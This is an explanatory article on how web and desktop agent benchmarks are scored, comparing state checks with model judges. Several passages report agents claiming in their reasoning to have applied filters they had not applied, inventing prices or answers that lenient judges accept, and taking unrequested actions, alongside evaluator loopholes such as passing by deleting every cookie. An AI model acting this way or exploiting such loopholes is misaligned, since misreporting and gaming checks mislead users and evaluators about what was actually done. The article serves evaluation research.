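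The main advantage of network records is that they can be scored offline, so a researcher who finds a mistake in an evaluator can correct it and rescore old runs without restarting the websites or rerunning the agent. The checks also keep working when a page's layout changes.

But a network record is part of the trajectory, not of the final state. It shows that the browser sent the right request and the server accepted it. This is slightly weaker evidence than the stored record, because a site can return a success code along with a page that reports an error. Relying on network records also ties the score to one way of doing the task. *Securing Web Agents with the Compile-Then-Execute Paradigm* (2026) tests an agent called Baya, which can use a site's API and so may never produce the browser request that the evaluator checks for. To compare Baya fairly with a browser agent, the researchers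 kept WebArena Verified's corrected instructions but used WebArena's older checks of answers and pages for many tasks.

The revised benchmark produced about 11% fewer false fails on the one baseline agent that El Hattami and colleagues evaluated. They also selected 137 difficult tasks as a "Hard" subset, which cuts the cost of an evaluation by 83%, almost exactly in proportion to the drop from 812 tasks to 137. The current release, ServiceNow's *WebArena-Verified* (2026), has a larger hard subset of 258 tasks.

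Smaller tests give less precise scores. For an agent that passes about half the tasks, the 95% margin of error is roughly 3 percentage points with 812 tasks, 6 with 258 and 8 with 137. The 137-task subset would often fail to distinguish two agents whose true success rates differ by five points. *WebArena Verified* reports confidence intervals partly for this reason. It also averages results within each template before averaging across templates, so that templates with many tasks don't dominate the score.

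### How OSWorld checks a desktop

Desktop tasks need more kinds of check because every application stores its data differently. *OSWorld* (Xie, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) has 369 tasks on a computer running Ubuntu Linux, with applications such as Chrome, the LibreOffice office programs, the email program Thunderbird and the image editor GIMP. It scores them with 134 different evaluation functions, while WebArena has five by Xie and colleagues' count.

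One task is to delete the cookies that Amazon has left in Chrome. It runs in these steps:

1. The system starts a virtual machine (a simulated computer) from a saved snapshot, then copies in any files and opens any programs that the task needs.
2. The agent works with the mouse and keyboard until it declares the task done, declares it impossible or reaches the step limit, which was 15 in the original experiments.
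3. Some tasks then need post-processing, such as saving a file or reopening an application so that its data is available.
4. A *getter* function fetches the relevant part of the final state, here Chrome's stored cookies.
5. An *evaluator* function tests what the getter returned, here whether any of Amazon's cookies are left.

If the evaluator checks only that Amazon's cookies are gone, an agent that deletes every cookie in the browser also passes, although the user then has to log in everywhere again.

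The getters have to look in quite different places:

| Application | What the check can examine |
|---|---|
| LibreOffice | The saved file, either against a reference copy or for particular properties, such as frozen rows |
| Chrome | The running browser, through a tool that controls it from outside |
| Thunderbird | Files in the user's profile folder, after decrypting account details if necessary |
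| VS Code (a code editor) | The edited files, the settings file, or internal data from a purpose-built extension |
| GIMP | The saved image or GIMP's configuration files |

An email that the agent has written but not sent may not be in any file yet, so for such tasks the getter reads the *accessibility tree*, a structured description of what is on the screen that operating systems provide for tools such as screen readers. If the right answer changes over time, as a researcher's citation count does, the task's author specifies in advance how to find it, and the getter looks up the current value during scoring.

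Post-processing can make the state being checked slightly different from the one the agent left. If the evaluation script saves a document before checking it, an agent that made the right edits but did not save them can still pass. Without that step, however, the script might have nothing to read.

Thirty of OSWorld's 369 tasks are impossible, usually because they require a feature that the application doesn't have. An agent passes these tasks by declaring failure, so an agent that declared failure on every task would score 8.1%, more than most of the agents in the original paper.

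To find bad checks, each OSWorld task's author tried the evaluator on test cases, and then two people who hadn't written the task attempted it. Their attempts can reveal correct solutions that the author didn't foresee, but two attempts per task can cover only a few of the ways an agent might complete it.

### OpenComputer's verifiers

In OSWorld, people wrote the checks task by task. *OpenComputer* (Wei, Ma and colleagues, 2026) instead used an AI agent to write one *verifier* for each of 33 desktop applications, and many tasks can share the same verifier. A verifier is a Python program that runs on the same simulated computer as the application. Verifiers have an average of 17.7 *endpoints* each, which are commands that return JSON. Some endpoints report part of the application's state, such as the list of open tabs, and others test a condition, such as whether a certain tag exists.

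To write a verifier, the agent lists the kinds of state the application has and finds the most reliable way to read each one. For a browser, that is often the debugging interface that web developers use. For LibreOffice, it may be UNO, an interface that lets other programs inspect an open document. Many applications keep their settings and history in small SQLite databases, which the verifier can query directly. The agent then tests the verifier's endpoints on the real application, with cases that should pass and cases that should fail.

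Wei and colleagues generated 1,000 tasks for these applications. Their system proposes realistic goals first and then looks for a way to check them, because a language model that proposed only tasks that existing endpoints could check would favour whatever is easy to check. If the application's state contains the necessary information but no endpoint returns it, the system adds one.

Code still could not check some goals. In the diagram editor Draw.io, a file may list two boxes and an arrow without making it clear whether the arrow visibly connects them. Wei and colleagues excluded 17 tasks with such a criterion from the benchmark. This keeps the scores reproducible, but it leaves fewer tasks whose success depends on how the result looks.

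### All-or-nothing and partial scores

An OpenComputer task has an average of 6.9 checks, and its score, or reward, is the share that pass:

*R* = *N*_pass / *N*_total.

Wei and colleagues also report the success rate, the share of tasks where every required check passes. If each check gives 1 or 0, a task's success is the product of its checks, as in τ-bench and ThinkingBox. *R* is the average of those checks.

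For example, one task asks the agent to create three nested collections in Zotero, a program for organising research papers. "Papers" should contain "Vision", which should contain "Object Detection". The five checks printed for the task test whether each collection exists and whether each of the inner two is in the right place. An agent that creates all three side by side passes three checks, and so does an agent that nests the first two correctly but never creates the third. Both get *R* = 0.6 but fail the task.

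The two measures can give quite different pictures of the same agents. The last column below follows from the other two, because a successful task always has *R* = 1:

| Model | Success rate | Average *R* | Average *R* on failed tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 68.3% | 88.4% | 63% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 64.4% | 76.6% | 34% |
| Kimi-K2.6 | 58.8% | 70.7% | 29% |
| Qwen-3.5-27B | 32.3% | 59.4% | 40% |
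| Gemini 3 Flash | 16.4% | 37.0% | 25% |
| EvoCUA-8B | 10.9% | 38.1% | 31% |

GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 complete similar numbers of tasks. But when GPT-5.4 fails, it has usually done most of the task, while Sonnet has done about a third on average. This matters to developers because forgetting a last detail and getting stuck early call for different fixes. The measures can also rank agents differently. For example, Gemini 3 Flash completes more tasks than EvoCUA-8B but has a slightly lower average *R*.

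Partial scores depend on how the author divides up the task, and some checks may pass before the agent has done anything. In one task, the agent has to turn a piano piece into a quartet in the music program MuseScore. Two of the nine checks printed for this task are that the original file still exists and that the piece still has four bars in 4/4 time. Both are sensible safeguards against damage, but an agent that does nothing passes them and scores 2/9, or 22%. An average *R* of 30% may therefore represent very little progress.

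More checks don't necessarily make a pass more reliable either. One of the nine MuseScore checks requires at least 52 notes, the correct total for the four parts. But none of the printed checks compares the pitches the agent had to write for the viola and cello, so an agent could pass them all with wrong notes in those parts.

All-or-nothing scoring matches what a user needs more closely than partial scoring does. A spreadsheet of sales commissions that passes six of seven checks may still result in wrong payments. However, partial scores are more informative for comparing weak agents or training new ones, because all-or-nothing scoring gives an agent zero until it completes a task, even if it is improving.

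Neither measure shows when an agent made progress or whether it later undid its own work. Gan and colleagues therefore divided each WebArena-Lite task into subgoals and checked them after every step. If task *i* has *m*ᵢ subgoals, and *z*ᵢₖₜ is 1 when subgoal *k* holds after step *t* and 0 otherwise, progress is

*P*ᵢ(*t*) = (1/*m*ᵢ) × Σₖ *z*ᵢₖₜ.

A fall in *P* means that the agent left a correct page or overwrote a correct entry. A run that reaches *P* = 1 but still scores zero is worth checking, because either the evaluator made a mistake, or the agent finished the job and then spoiled it or never gave the required answer. In Gan and colleagues' runs, the first few actions often produced the largest gains, while agents spent more of the later steps rechecking, recovering and repeating searches. Checking every step takes much more work than checking the final state, and their reviewers relied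 on screenshots and site records as well as programs.

### Scores then and now

The first agents tested on these benchmarks did much worse than people. In 2023 the best GPT-4 agent completed 14.4% of WebArena's tasks, while computer science students completed 78.2% of a sample of them. In 2024 the best agent on OSWorld completed 12.2% of its tasks, while people who were new to the applications completed 72.4%.

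WebArena agents now score almost as high as the students. In late November 2026, WebTactix, an agent built on DeepSeek-V3.2, led Steel.dev's leaderboard with 74.3%. That figure leaves out 13 tasks marked "N/A", and counting them as failures would lower it to 73.2%. OpAgent and ColorBrowserAgent followed with 71.6% and 71.2%. The top ten results all date from February 2026 or earlier, so the leaderboard probably understates what the newest models can do.

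OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-5.4* reports that the model scored 67.3% on the corrected tasks of WebArena-Verified and 75.0% on OSWorld-Verified, a repaired version of OSWorld. The second score is above the human figure of 72.4%.

How a team runs the agent can matter as much as the model. GPT-5.5, a later model than GPT-5.4, passed only 30.9% of WebArena-Lite tasks in Gan and colleagues' best set-up, or 38.2% after human correction. Gan and colleagues used different tasks and evaluators from those in OpenAI's test, and they stopped each run after at most 25 actions.

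Newer web tasks are even harder. *WebArena-Pro* has 300 tasks on 20 self-hosted applications, and some tasks require the agent to understand audio or video. The best agent in its tests, Gemini 3.1 Pro, completed 37.0% of the tasks with a limit of 50 steps.

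## How a model judge reads a recorded run

WebArena and OSWorld can check an agent's work with programs because somebody prepared the right result for each task. That is often impossible on live websites, where prices and stock change and an outside tester cannot query the database, so researchers usually give a recording of the run to a model judge instead.

A model judge takes a task and a view of the recorded run and outputs a verdict. It is typically an existing model with a written prompt. Swapping in a newer model is easy, so most of the design work goes into deciding what the judge sees of the run.

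A model judge can miss an agent's mistake if it is given only part of the run. *The Art of Building Verifiers for Computer Use Agents* (Rosset, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) describes a run in which an agent had to find the cheapest certified pre-owned Porsche 911 that met several conditions. The agent set the right filters and sorted the cars by price, but chose one even though a cheaper car was visible in the results. A judge needs both the screenshot of the results and the agent's answer to detect this, and several widely used judges don't reliably get both.

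### The last screen or every screen

In *Autonomous Evaluation and Refinement of Digital Agents*, Pan, Zhang and colleagues (2024) gave their judge the user's request, the list of the agent's actions, the last screenshot and the agent's reply. The judge, a version of GPT-4 that accepts images (GPT-4V), wrote out its reasoning and then answered "success" or "failure". If the user wanted information, the reply had to contain it. If the user wanted to reach a page or change something, the judge was to ignore the reply and rely on the actions and the final page.

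The list of actions can show mistakes that aren't visible on the last screen. For example, an agent that has to name a shop's most-searched items should first sort them by number of searches. If its actions don't include sorting, the answer is probably wrong. Adding earlier screenshots didn't improve the verdicts in preliminary tests. Pan and colleagues attribute this to the difficulty models then had with long inputs.

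On recorded WebArena runs, this judge was compared with WebArena's own state checks rather than with human graders, and it agreed with the checks 80.6% of the time. A judge that always answered "failure" would have done better, agreeing 85.6% of the time, because the agent completed only 14.4% of the tasks.

Still, the verdicts were useful for deciding when an agent should retry a task. Pan and colleagues had an agent reflect and try again whenever the judge declared a failure, for up to three rounds, which raised its success rate by 29% in relative terms, as measured by WebArena's programs. A judge that always answered "failure" would have made the agent redo tasks it had already completed, and in their preliminary tests such repeats nearly always failed.

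Pan and colleagues also examined 30 of the disagreements between the judge and the programs. They attributed about half to faulty reasoning by the judge and only 5% to misread screenshots. Another 30% came from ambiguous tasks or success criteria, where the program's verdict may be no better than the judge's. On 120 Android phone tasks, the same judge's verdicts matched those of people 90.6% of the time.

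*WebVoyager* (He, Yao and colleagues, 2024) introduces a benchmark of 643 tasks on 15 live websites. One task asks for the nearest place to collect an iPad cover, and the right answer depends on that day's stock. Only 22.3% of the tasks have an answer that stays the same even for a short time.

Their judge, also GPT-4V, receives the task, the agent's final answer and the screenshots, but not the actions. He and colleagues tested it with different numbers of screenshots on 300 tasks that people had labelled:

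| Screenshots given to the judge | Agreement with people | Cohen's kappa |
|---|---|---|
| Last one | 75.3% | 0.51 |
| Last two | 79.7% | 0.59 |
| Last three | 81.3% | 0.62 |
| All | 85.3% | 0.70 |

Earlier screenshots clearly helped here, perhaps partly because this judge had no list of actions to make up for missing screens. With all the screenshots, it agreed with the final human labels about as well as the three annotators had agreed with one another before discussing their differences.

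A weakness of this judge is that it is supposed to accept claims in the agent's answer that no screenshot shows. The prompt gives priority to a screenshot only when it contradicts the answer. Accepting such claims could help an agent that read a fact in a PDF, but it also allows an agent to pass with an invented price if the real one never appeared on screen.

### Summaries and selected screenshots

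*NNetNav* (Murty, Zhu and colleagues, 2024) uses a model judge to select training data. A language model first explores a website without a set task. It then generates an instruction that would explain what it did, and the judge rates how well the run carries out that instruction.

After each action, a model compares the page before and after and describes the change in one or two sentences. The judge reads these summaries instead of the pages and gives a score from 1 to 5. A 5 means no errors, a 4 means minor errors or a task more than 70% complete, and a 3 or lower means little progress. The system repeats this check every four actions and abandons runs that don't amount to a sensible task.

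Summaries make long runs much shorter. But the model that writes them isn't given the task, so it can leave out the detail that decides whether the agent succeeded. For the Porsche run, the summary "the page now lists cars sorted by price" would be accurate but wouldn't help the judge.

Murty and colleagues do not report how often this judge agrees with people or programs. As indirect evidence, they report that training the small model Llama-3.1-8B on the selected runs raised its success rate on WebArena from 1.0% to 16.3%. The system as a whole therefore produces useful training data, but such data can be useful even when many verdicts are wrong, so the result is little evidence of how accurately the judge would score a benchmark.

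Xue, Qi and colleagues (2025), in *An Illusion of Progress?*, tested six agents on Online-Mind2Web, a benchmark of 300 tasks on 136 live websites. One of the agents, OpenAI's Operator, often produced more than 100 screenshots in a run. That is too many for a judge to examine well at once, while the last one alone leaves out too much. Their judge, WebJudge, therefore selects screenshots in three steps:

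1. A model extracts the task's *key points*, such as a price limit or the word "cheapest", without adding requirements of its own.
2. It describes each screenshot and rates its relevance to the task from 1 to 5. WebJudge keeps those rated 3 or higher.
3. It receives the task, the key points, the selected screenshots and the full list of actions, and returns "success" or "failure".

The instructions for the third step are strict about search filters. If the user wants something between $25 and $200 and the agent sets the filter to $0–$200, the run fails, even though the agent might still have picked a suitable item.

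WebJudge doesn't receive the agent's final answer, because some agents don't give one and others make things up. This keeps invented answers from misleading the judge, but it also means the judge can't detect them. In the Porsche run, WebJudge could confirm every filter without receiving the agent's recommendation of a car.

At least two people labelled each run, and a third resolved disagreements. With OpenAI's o4-mini as the model, WebJudge agreed with these labels 85.7% of the time on average, compared with 78.7% for the WebVoyager judge and 79.5% for Pan's judge. The two older judges agreed with the labels less often as Operator's runs grew longer, while WebJudge's agreement stayed fairly high even at 80 actions. Xue and colleagues attribute many of the WebVoyager judge's false passes to invented final answers.

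The original agreement figures for the four judges come from different runs and different references, so they don't show which judge is best:

| Judge | What it receives besides the task | Original agreement | Reference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pan's judge | All actions, last screenshot, final answer | 80.6% | WebArena's programs |
| WebVoyager | All screenshots, final answer | 85.3% | People |
| NNetNav | A summary of each page change | Not reported | None |
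| WebJudge | All actions, selected screenshots | 85.7% | People |

### The Universal Verifier, step by step

Rosset and colleagues, who work at Microsoft and the browser company Browserbase, designed a more elaborate judge called the Universal Verifier. Like the other four, it works from a recording and cannot query the website. It receives the actions, the screenshots and the final answer, and it gathers evidence separately for each requirement of the task. With some of the smaller steps merged, it works like this:

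1. **Write a rubric.** A model breaks the task into criteria worth different numbers of points. It bases them on the task alone, because when an earlier version wrote and scored the rubric in one go, it tailored the criteria to what the agent had done.
2. **Score the actions.** The verifier makes a first pass through the rubric using only the text record of the run. With screenshots available, a model may find support for a claim that the agent had no basis for making.
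3. **Rate the screenshots.** It rates every screenshot against every criterion. The result is a *relevance matrix*, a table with a row for each screenshot and a column for each criterion.
4. **Extract evidence.** For each criterion, it selects the *k* most relevant screenshots and notes what each one shows. When ratings are tied, it prefers the later screenshot, which is more likely to be up to date.
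5. **Settle the conditions.** Some criteria apply only in certain circumstances, such as "if organic blueberries are unavailable, buy ordinary ones". The verifier uses the evidence to decide which of them count.
6. **Rescore.** It corrects any assumptions in the rubric that turned out to be wrong and scores the criteria again, this time with the screenshots. Where they contradict the agent's claims, the screenshots take priority.
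7. **Look for side effects.** It searches the run for lasting changes that nobody requested.
8. **Decide the outcome.** A separate verdict answers whether a reasonable user would consider the task done.
9. **Diagnose failures.** It assigns each error to a type from a fixed list and identifies the step where it happened.

The verifier can repeat the rescoring, side-effect and outcome steps several times, then take the median process score and the majority verdict on the outcome.

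Writing good rubrics was difficult. In one task, the agent had to find a live music event in Nashville and songs by its performers. An early rubric also required ticket information and web links, which the user hadn't requested, and the agent failed with 5 points out of 9. It passed with 5 out of 6 under the improved rubric. Rosset and colleagues estimate that better rubrics alone produced about half of the verifier's gain in kappa during development.

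Rating screenshots by criterion makes the verifier less likely to miss evidence that appears only briefly. In a run where the agent had to identify a recommended face wash and buy it on Amazon, one screenshot scored 10 for identifying the product and 0 for the two Amazon criteria. The last screenshot scored 0 for identifying the product, 6 for finding it on Amazon and 10 for progress towards the purchase. WebJudge, by contrast, gives each screenshot a single rating for the whole task.

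The verifier can catch small errors this way. One agent wrote that an image-captioning model had improved on a standard measure by 6.2%, but the figure in the abstract it had opened was 2.8%. The search for side effects catches unrequested actions. An agent asked only to compare delivery options for a car part also put the part in the shopping cart, which no criterion in the rubric covered.

### Separate scores for process and outcome

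The process score is the share of available points that the agent earned:

*r*_proc = (sum of points earned) / (sum of maximum points),

where both sums include only the criteria that apply. Rosset and colleagues give a rubric for finding the price of a window seat on a direct AirAsia flight from Singapore to Langkawi and back. If no flights are available on the given dates, the agent should report that instead. The third column below shows their run, and the fourth shows an invented case in which there are no flights and the agent correctly reports this.

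| Criterion | Maximum | Flights exist | No flights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search for the right route and dates | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Determine whether there are direct flights | 7 | 7 | 7 |
| Report the price of a window seat, if there are flights | 4 | 1 | Does not apply |
| Process score | | 10/13 ≈ 0.77 | 9/9 = 1.00 |

If the last criterion counted as zero in the invented case, the score would be 9/13, or 0.69. The agent would lose points for not reporting a price that doesn't exist. The lower score would also change the verdict from success to failure in the human comparison, where Rosset and colleagues require a process score of at least 0.8.

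The verifier is also meant to penalise each mistake only once. In another run, the agent had to find the net worth of whichever member of two boy bands had the longest surname. It chose Timberlake over Kirkpatrick and lost points for that, but not for then looking up Timberlake's net worth. The outcome was still a failure because the user got the wrong answer.

Process and outcome scores can also differ when something outside the agent's control blocks it. An agent that finds the right product, hits a login wall and reports the problem can get full marks for process but fails on outcome. Developers can use the two scores together to separate failures that a better agent could avoid from those it could not.

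Both scores require judging what users care about. Rosset and colleagues assume that most people would accept $5.95 rounded to $6, but not an extra warranty they never asked for. If a user disagrees with these assumptions, the verifier may misjudge the outcome even when it has read every screenshot correctly.

### How the judges did on CUAVerifierBench

To compare judges, Rosset and colleagues released CUAVerifierBench, a set of 246 recorded runs with human labels for both process and outcome. All the runs come from Fara-7B, a small Microsoft model that operates a web browser. Microsoft's annotators labelled 140 of them. The other 106 are attempts at Online-Mind2Web tasks, and at least two annotators working for Browserbase labelled each one.

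The table shows how well three judges matched the human outcome labels. The false-fail rate is the share of successful runs that the judge marked as failed.

| Runs | Judge and model | Agreement | Kappa | False-pass rate | False-fail rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft, 140 | WebVoyager, GPT-4o | 67% | 0.31 | 45% | 24% |
| | WebJudge, o4-mini | 72% | 0.44 | 22% | 33% |
| | Universal Verifier, GPT-5.2 | 81% | 0.64 | 1% | 32% |
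| Browserbase, 106 | WebVoyager, GPT-4o | 48% | 0.13 | 60% | 12% |
| | WebJudge, o4-mini | 64% | 0.26 | 40% | 12% |
| | Universal Verifier, GPT-5.2 | 88% | 0.58 | 8% | 31% |

The Universal Verifier rarely passes a failed run, but it rejects nearly a third of successful ones. However, neither set of runs is a clean test. The developers used the Microsoft runs to guide 32 rounds of design changes, so the 1% rate of passing failed runs may be too optimistic for new tasks.

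The Browserbase labels have a different problem, because annotators could revise them after seeing the verifier's verdict and reasoning. The table uses the revised labels. Against the first labels, which annotators made without seeing the verifier's output, the verifier's kappa was only 0.39 and its false-fail rate was 62%. Rosset and colleagues conclude that the verifier agrees with people about as well as people agree with each other. That holds for the revised labels, but on the first labels the annotators' kappa with each other was higher, at 0.57.

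The annotators changed 34 of their outcome judgements after seeing the verifier's output, 33 of them towards its verdict. The published error rates imply that the number of runs labelled as successes fell from about 30 to about 17. Some of these changes were clearly right, as in the Porsche run, where the annotator had missed a cheaper car that the verifier's output identified. But the annotators saw only one judge's arguments, so they may have deferred to it on less clear-cut runs. Fresh annotators could settle this by reviewing the disputed runs without knowing which judge produced which arguments.

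In their first yes-or-no judgements of the Browserbase runs, two annotators agreed less about process (a kappa of 0.45) than about outcome (0.57). The verifier's kappa for process was 0.43 on these runs and 0.59 on Microsoft's.

### Why 85% agreement did not carry over

WebVoyager and WebJudge each agreed with people about 85% of the time in their original tests. On CUAVerifierBench, the false-pass rate was at least 45% for WebVoyager and at least 22% for WebJudge. The results look so different partly because agreement is measured across all runs, while the false-pass rate includes only failed runs.

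The original results allow an estimate of the earlier false-pass rates. Suppose a judge agrees with people on a share *a* of runs, the judge passes a share *j*, and people pass a share *h*. False passes and false fails together make up 1 − *a* of the runs, and false passes minus false fails equal *j* − *h*. The false-pass rate is therefore

(1 − *a* + *j* − *h*) / (2 × (1 − *h*)).

WebJudge agreed with people on 83.7% of Operator's runs. It passed 58.3% of the runs, while people passed 61.3%. From these figures, WebJudge passed about 17% of the runs that people failed. Across all six agents, this rate was about 9%. For the WebVoyager judge, it was also about 17%, if people passed the 300 labelled tasks at the same rate as the whole benchmark (59.1%).

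The false-pass rates did rise on the new runs. Agreement on WebVoyager's original runs was 85.3%, so even if every disagreement had been a false pass, the rate would have been only about 36%, not 45%. Agreement also fell on the Microsoft runs, to 67% for WebVoyager and 72% for WebJudge.

A likely reason is that the new labels cover things the old judges were not designed to check. Xue and colleagues' annotators labelled runs using the task, actions and screenshots, much the same evidence that WebJudge uses. The CUAVerifierBench annotators also considered whether the agent gave the user a correct answer. In one run, the agent found the names of the Brooklyn neighbourhood maps that the user wanted but never passed them on. WebJudge doesn't receive the answer, so it can't directly detect the omission.

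A judge's error rate also depends on the agent it scores. By the Universal Verifier's count, Fara-7B made about 0.9 unsupported or false claims per run on Online-Mind2Web, compared with 0.4 for an agent based on GPT-5. A judge that accepts claims the screenshots don't show, as WebVoyager's does, will make more mistakes with an agent like Fara-7B.

The comparison may also favour the Universal Verifier. Microsoft's annotators followed the same principles that Rosset and colleagues built into it, while the older judges had different instructions. When the annotators changed their minds about runs in the Browserbase set, some passes by the other judges became false passes. WebVoyager's judge also ran on GPT-4o instead of the original GPT-4V. In earlier tests by He and colleagues, GPT-4o was more lenient, passing 63.0% of one agent's runs while GPT-4V passed 57.1%.

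Rosset and colleagues tested whether the newer model explained the Universal Verifier's advantage by running both older judges on GPT-5.2. On the Microsoft runs, WebVoyager's false-pass rate fell from 45% to 10%, but its false-fail rate rose from 24% to 44%. Its kappa improved from 0.31 to 0.43, still well below the Universal Verifier's 0.64. The Universal Verifier's design therefore seems to matter, at least on the runs its developers used to refine it.

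But the near-zero false-pass rate depends partly on the model. When GPT-5.1 scored the Microsoft runs with rubrics written by GPT-5.2, the false-pass rate was 12% and the false-fail rate was 14%. When GPT-5.2 did the scoring, the rates were 0% and 28%. GPT-5.1 still agreed better with people, with a kappa of 0.74 against 0.68 for GPT-5.2.

The choice of judge can greatly change a benchmark score. On 593 WebVoyager runs, the GPT-5 agent's success rate was 90.6% according to the benchmark's own judge and 71.0% according to the Universal Verifier's outcome verdicts. For Fara-7B, the figures were 74.6% and 37.9%. The true rates probably lie in between, since WebVoyager's judge tends to pass bad runs and the Universal Verifier tends to fail good ones.

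## Both methods tested on the same runs

The agreement figures in the previous sections come from different runs, tasks and labels, so comparing them doesn't show whether state checks or model judges are more accurate. Two studies each scored a single set of attempts with both methods and compared the verdicts with human ones. In AgentRewardBench, the best model judge did slightly better than the benchmarks' own checks, but in OpenComputer the state checks did much better than the judge.

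### AgentRewardBench

Lù and colleagues collected 1,302 trajectories from four agents on 351 tasks. The agents ran on GPT-4o, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Llama 3.3 and Qwen2.5-VL, and the tasks came from five benchmarks:

- WebArena
- VisualWebArena, a sister benchmark whose tasks depend on images
- WorkArena, which uses the office platform ServiceNow
- WorkArena++, a harder version of WorkArena with several sub-tasks per task
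- AssistantBench, where the agent looks for an answer on the live web

Six experts who research web agents labelled the runs using the screenshots, the actions and the agent's reasoning. For each run, an expert answered whether the agent succeeded, whether it took unnecessary actions that could have side effects, and whether it repeated actions without making progress. The 89.3% agreement between experts comes from the GPT-4o agent's WebArena runs, which a second expert also labelled.

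The test set contains 1,106 of the runs. Lù and colleagues scored it with each benchmark's official rules and with 12 model judges, including Pan's judge and the one from NNetNav. They also designed a simpler judge that makes a single call to a model. This judge receives the goal, the last page as either a screenshot or an accessibility tree, and the address, action and reasoning at each step.

No judge reached 70% precision. The closest was GPT-4o with the accessibility tree, at 69.8%. The published percentages are detailed enough to recover the underlying counts for this judge and the rules:

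| | Official rules | GPT-4o judge |
|---|---|---|
| Passed, of 295 real successes | 165 | 245 |
| Passed, of 811 real failures | 32 | 106 |
| Precision | 83.8% | 69.8% |
| Recall | 55.9% | 83.1% |
| Agreement with experts | 85.4% | 85.9% |
| Cohen's kappa | 0.58 | 0.66 |

The two graders made almost the same number of mistakes, 162 for the rules and 156 for the judge. But 130 of the rules' mistakes were false fails, while 106 of the judge's were false passes. A developer who wants clean training data would do better with the rules, since only 16% of the runs the rules pass are failures, compared with 30% for the judge. The judge gives a closer estimate of how often agents succeed.

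On WebArena alone, the rule-based checks agreed with the experts on 77% of runs and the model judge on 81%. Both are well below the 89.3% agreement between experts, although that figure covers only one agent.

The older judges did worse. Pan's judge had a precision of about 68% and a recall of about 72%, and nearly half of the runs that the NNetNav judge passed were failures. Giving a judge more evidence didn't always help. GPT-4o mini's precision as a judge was 64.5% with the last screenshot alone and 62.1% with both the screenshot and the accessibility tree.

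Judges were much worse at spotting side effects. The experts found possible side effects in 72 of the test runs. The GPT-4o judge caught 66 of these, but it flagged about 860 of the 1,106 runs, so only about 8% of its flags matched the experts' findings. It was much better at recognising repetition, with 80.4% precision and 96.9% recall.

### Four kinds of judge error

Lù and colleagues read through the GPT-4o judge's mistakes and describe four common kinds:

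| Kind of error | What the agent did | What the judge concluded |
|---|---|---|
| Grounding mismatch | Opened the second product in the first row instead of the second row, but wrote that it had the right one | The agent reached the correct page |
| Misleading reasoning | Failed several times to apply a search filter, then wrote that it had succeeded | The agent applied the filter |
| Missed detail | Found the cheapest cereal with a character on the box but never bought it, as the user had asked | The agent bought the cereal |
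| Misunderstood action | Found a driving time, then reported the task as impossible instead of giving the answer | The agent completed the task |

In the product and filter examples, the judge treated the agent's reasoning as evidence of what had happened. That error can't occur with a state check, which doesn't use the reasoning.

The rules had a different weakness, which was that they could fail a correct answer because of its wording. When a user asked for the national park closest to the largest city in Maine, an agent answered in a full sentence that it was Acadia National Park. The rule failed the run because it required the answer to be exactly "Acadia National Park".

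### From precision and recall to a success rate

Precision and recall determine how far a grader's reported success rate is from the true one. If a grader correctly passes *T* runs, then there are *T* / recall real successes, and the grader passed *T* / precision runs in total. Dividing the number passed by the number of real successes gives

reported rate / true rate = recall / precision.

The experts judged 26.7% of the test runs successful, while the official rules marked 17.8% as successful and the GPT-4o judge marked 31.7%. Dividing recall by precision gives the ratio of each method's success count to the experts' count, which is 0.559 / 0.838 ≈ 0.67 for the rules and 0.831 / 0.698 ≈ 1.19 for the judge.

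A grader can have a ratio of 1 and still be inaccurate. A grader with 50% precision and 50% recall would report exactly the right success rate, even though half of the runs it passed would be failures.

The ratio also hides differences between agents. These are the success rates on WebArena:

| Agent | Experts | Official rules | GPT-4o judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 55.1% | 30.8% | 64.1% |
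| GPT-4o | 42.3% | 25.6% | 50.0% |
| Qwen2.5-VL | 33.3% | 29.5% | 52.6% |
| Llama 3.3 | 22.4% | 18.4% | 27.6% |

The experts scored GPT-4o nine points above Qwen2.5-VL, but both the rules and the judge scored Qwen higher. The judge therefore inflated Qwen's score far more than GPT-4o's, even though the judge was a GPT-4o model.

These reversals come from very few tasks. Each of the two agents attempted 78 WebArena tasks, and Qwen led by three tasks under the rules and two under the judge. Across all five benchmarks, the experts again scored GPT-4o higher, by 31.3% to 22.3%. On this larger set, the judge ranked the agents in the same order as the experts (35.3% to 31.7%), but the rules still ranked Qwen first (19.5% to 16.3%).

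### Newer judges on the same runs

The agents and judges in AgentRewardBench are from 2025 or earlier, and newer judges behave differently on its runs. *To Jev or Not to Jev* (Subramanian, 2026) tested several on 292 test runs from WebArena, VisualWebArena and WorkArena. *SeekJudge* (Wan, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) presents a judge based on a small model with 9 billion parameters. The judge first turns the run into a text timeline, then generates questions about one screenshot at a time. The paper also quotes a result for WebJudge, the judge described in the previous section.

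| Grader | Precision | Recall | Reported rate / true rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Official rules | 83.8% | 55.9% | 0.67 |
| GPT-4o judge | 69.8% | 83.1% | 1.19 |
| WebJudge with o4-mini | 82.0% | 47.8% | 0.58 |
| SeekJudge-9B | 74.2% | 79.2% | 1.07 |
| GPT-5.6 with reasoning | 81.1% | 65.2% | 0.80 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 with reasoning | 89.3% | 54.3% | 0.61 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 88.9% | 34.8% | 0.39 |

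The GPT-5.6 and Claude judges report too few successes, as the official rules do. Opus 5.5 has roughly the same precision and recall as the rules. The comparison with GPT-4o isn't exact, because Subramanian used a smaller set of runs and gave the judges less evidence. The judges received no screenshots, at most 400 characters of reasoning per step and at most 12,000 characters of the last page. A strict judge may mark a successful run as a failure if the proof of success has been cut off.

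Part of the difference comes from how strict each judge is. Subramanian's judges returned a probability of success, and any run at 50% or above passed. If you pick one successful and one failed run at random, Opus gives the successful one the higher probability about 93% of the time. A lower threshold would let it pass more successful runs, but with somewhat lower precision.

But a threshold cannot make up for a weaker judge. Kev-4B, a small model that returns probabilities without writing text, had 88.0% recall but only 65.3% precision. When Subramanian raised its threshold until its precision matched GPT-5.6's, recall fell to 29.3%.

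Wan and colleagues used labels from AgentRewardBench, among others, to set how SeekJudge turns its scores into a verdict. This could have inflated its result, but its combined precision and recall score (F1) fell only from 76.6% to 75.9% when they tested it on runs they had not used for this fitting. The underlying model affects performance much more. With a general-purpose 8-billion-parameter model not trained as a judge, the same design had 90.1% recall and 46.3% precision, so its estimated success rate would be nearly twice the true rate.

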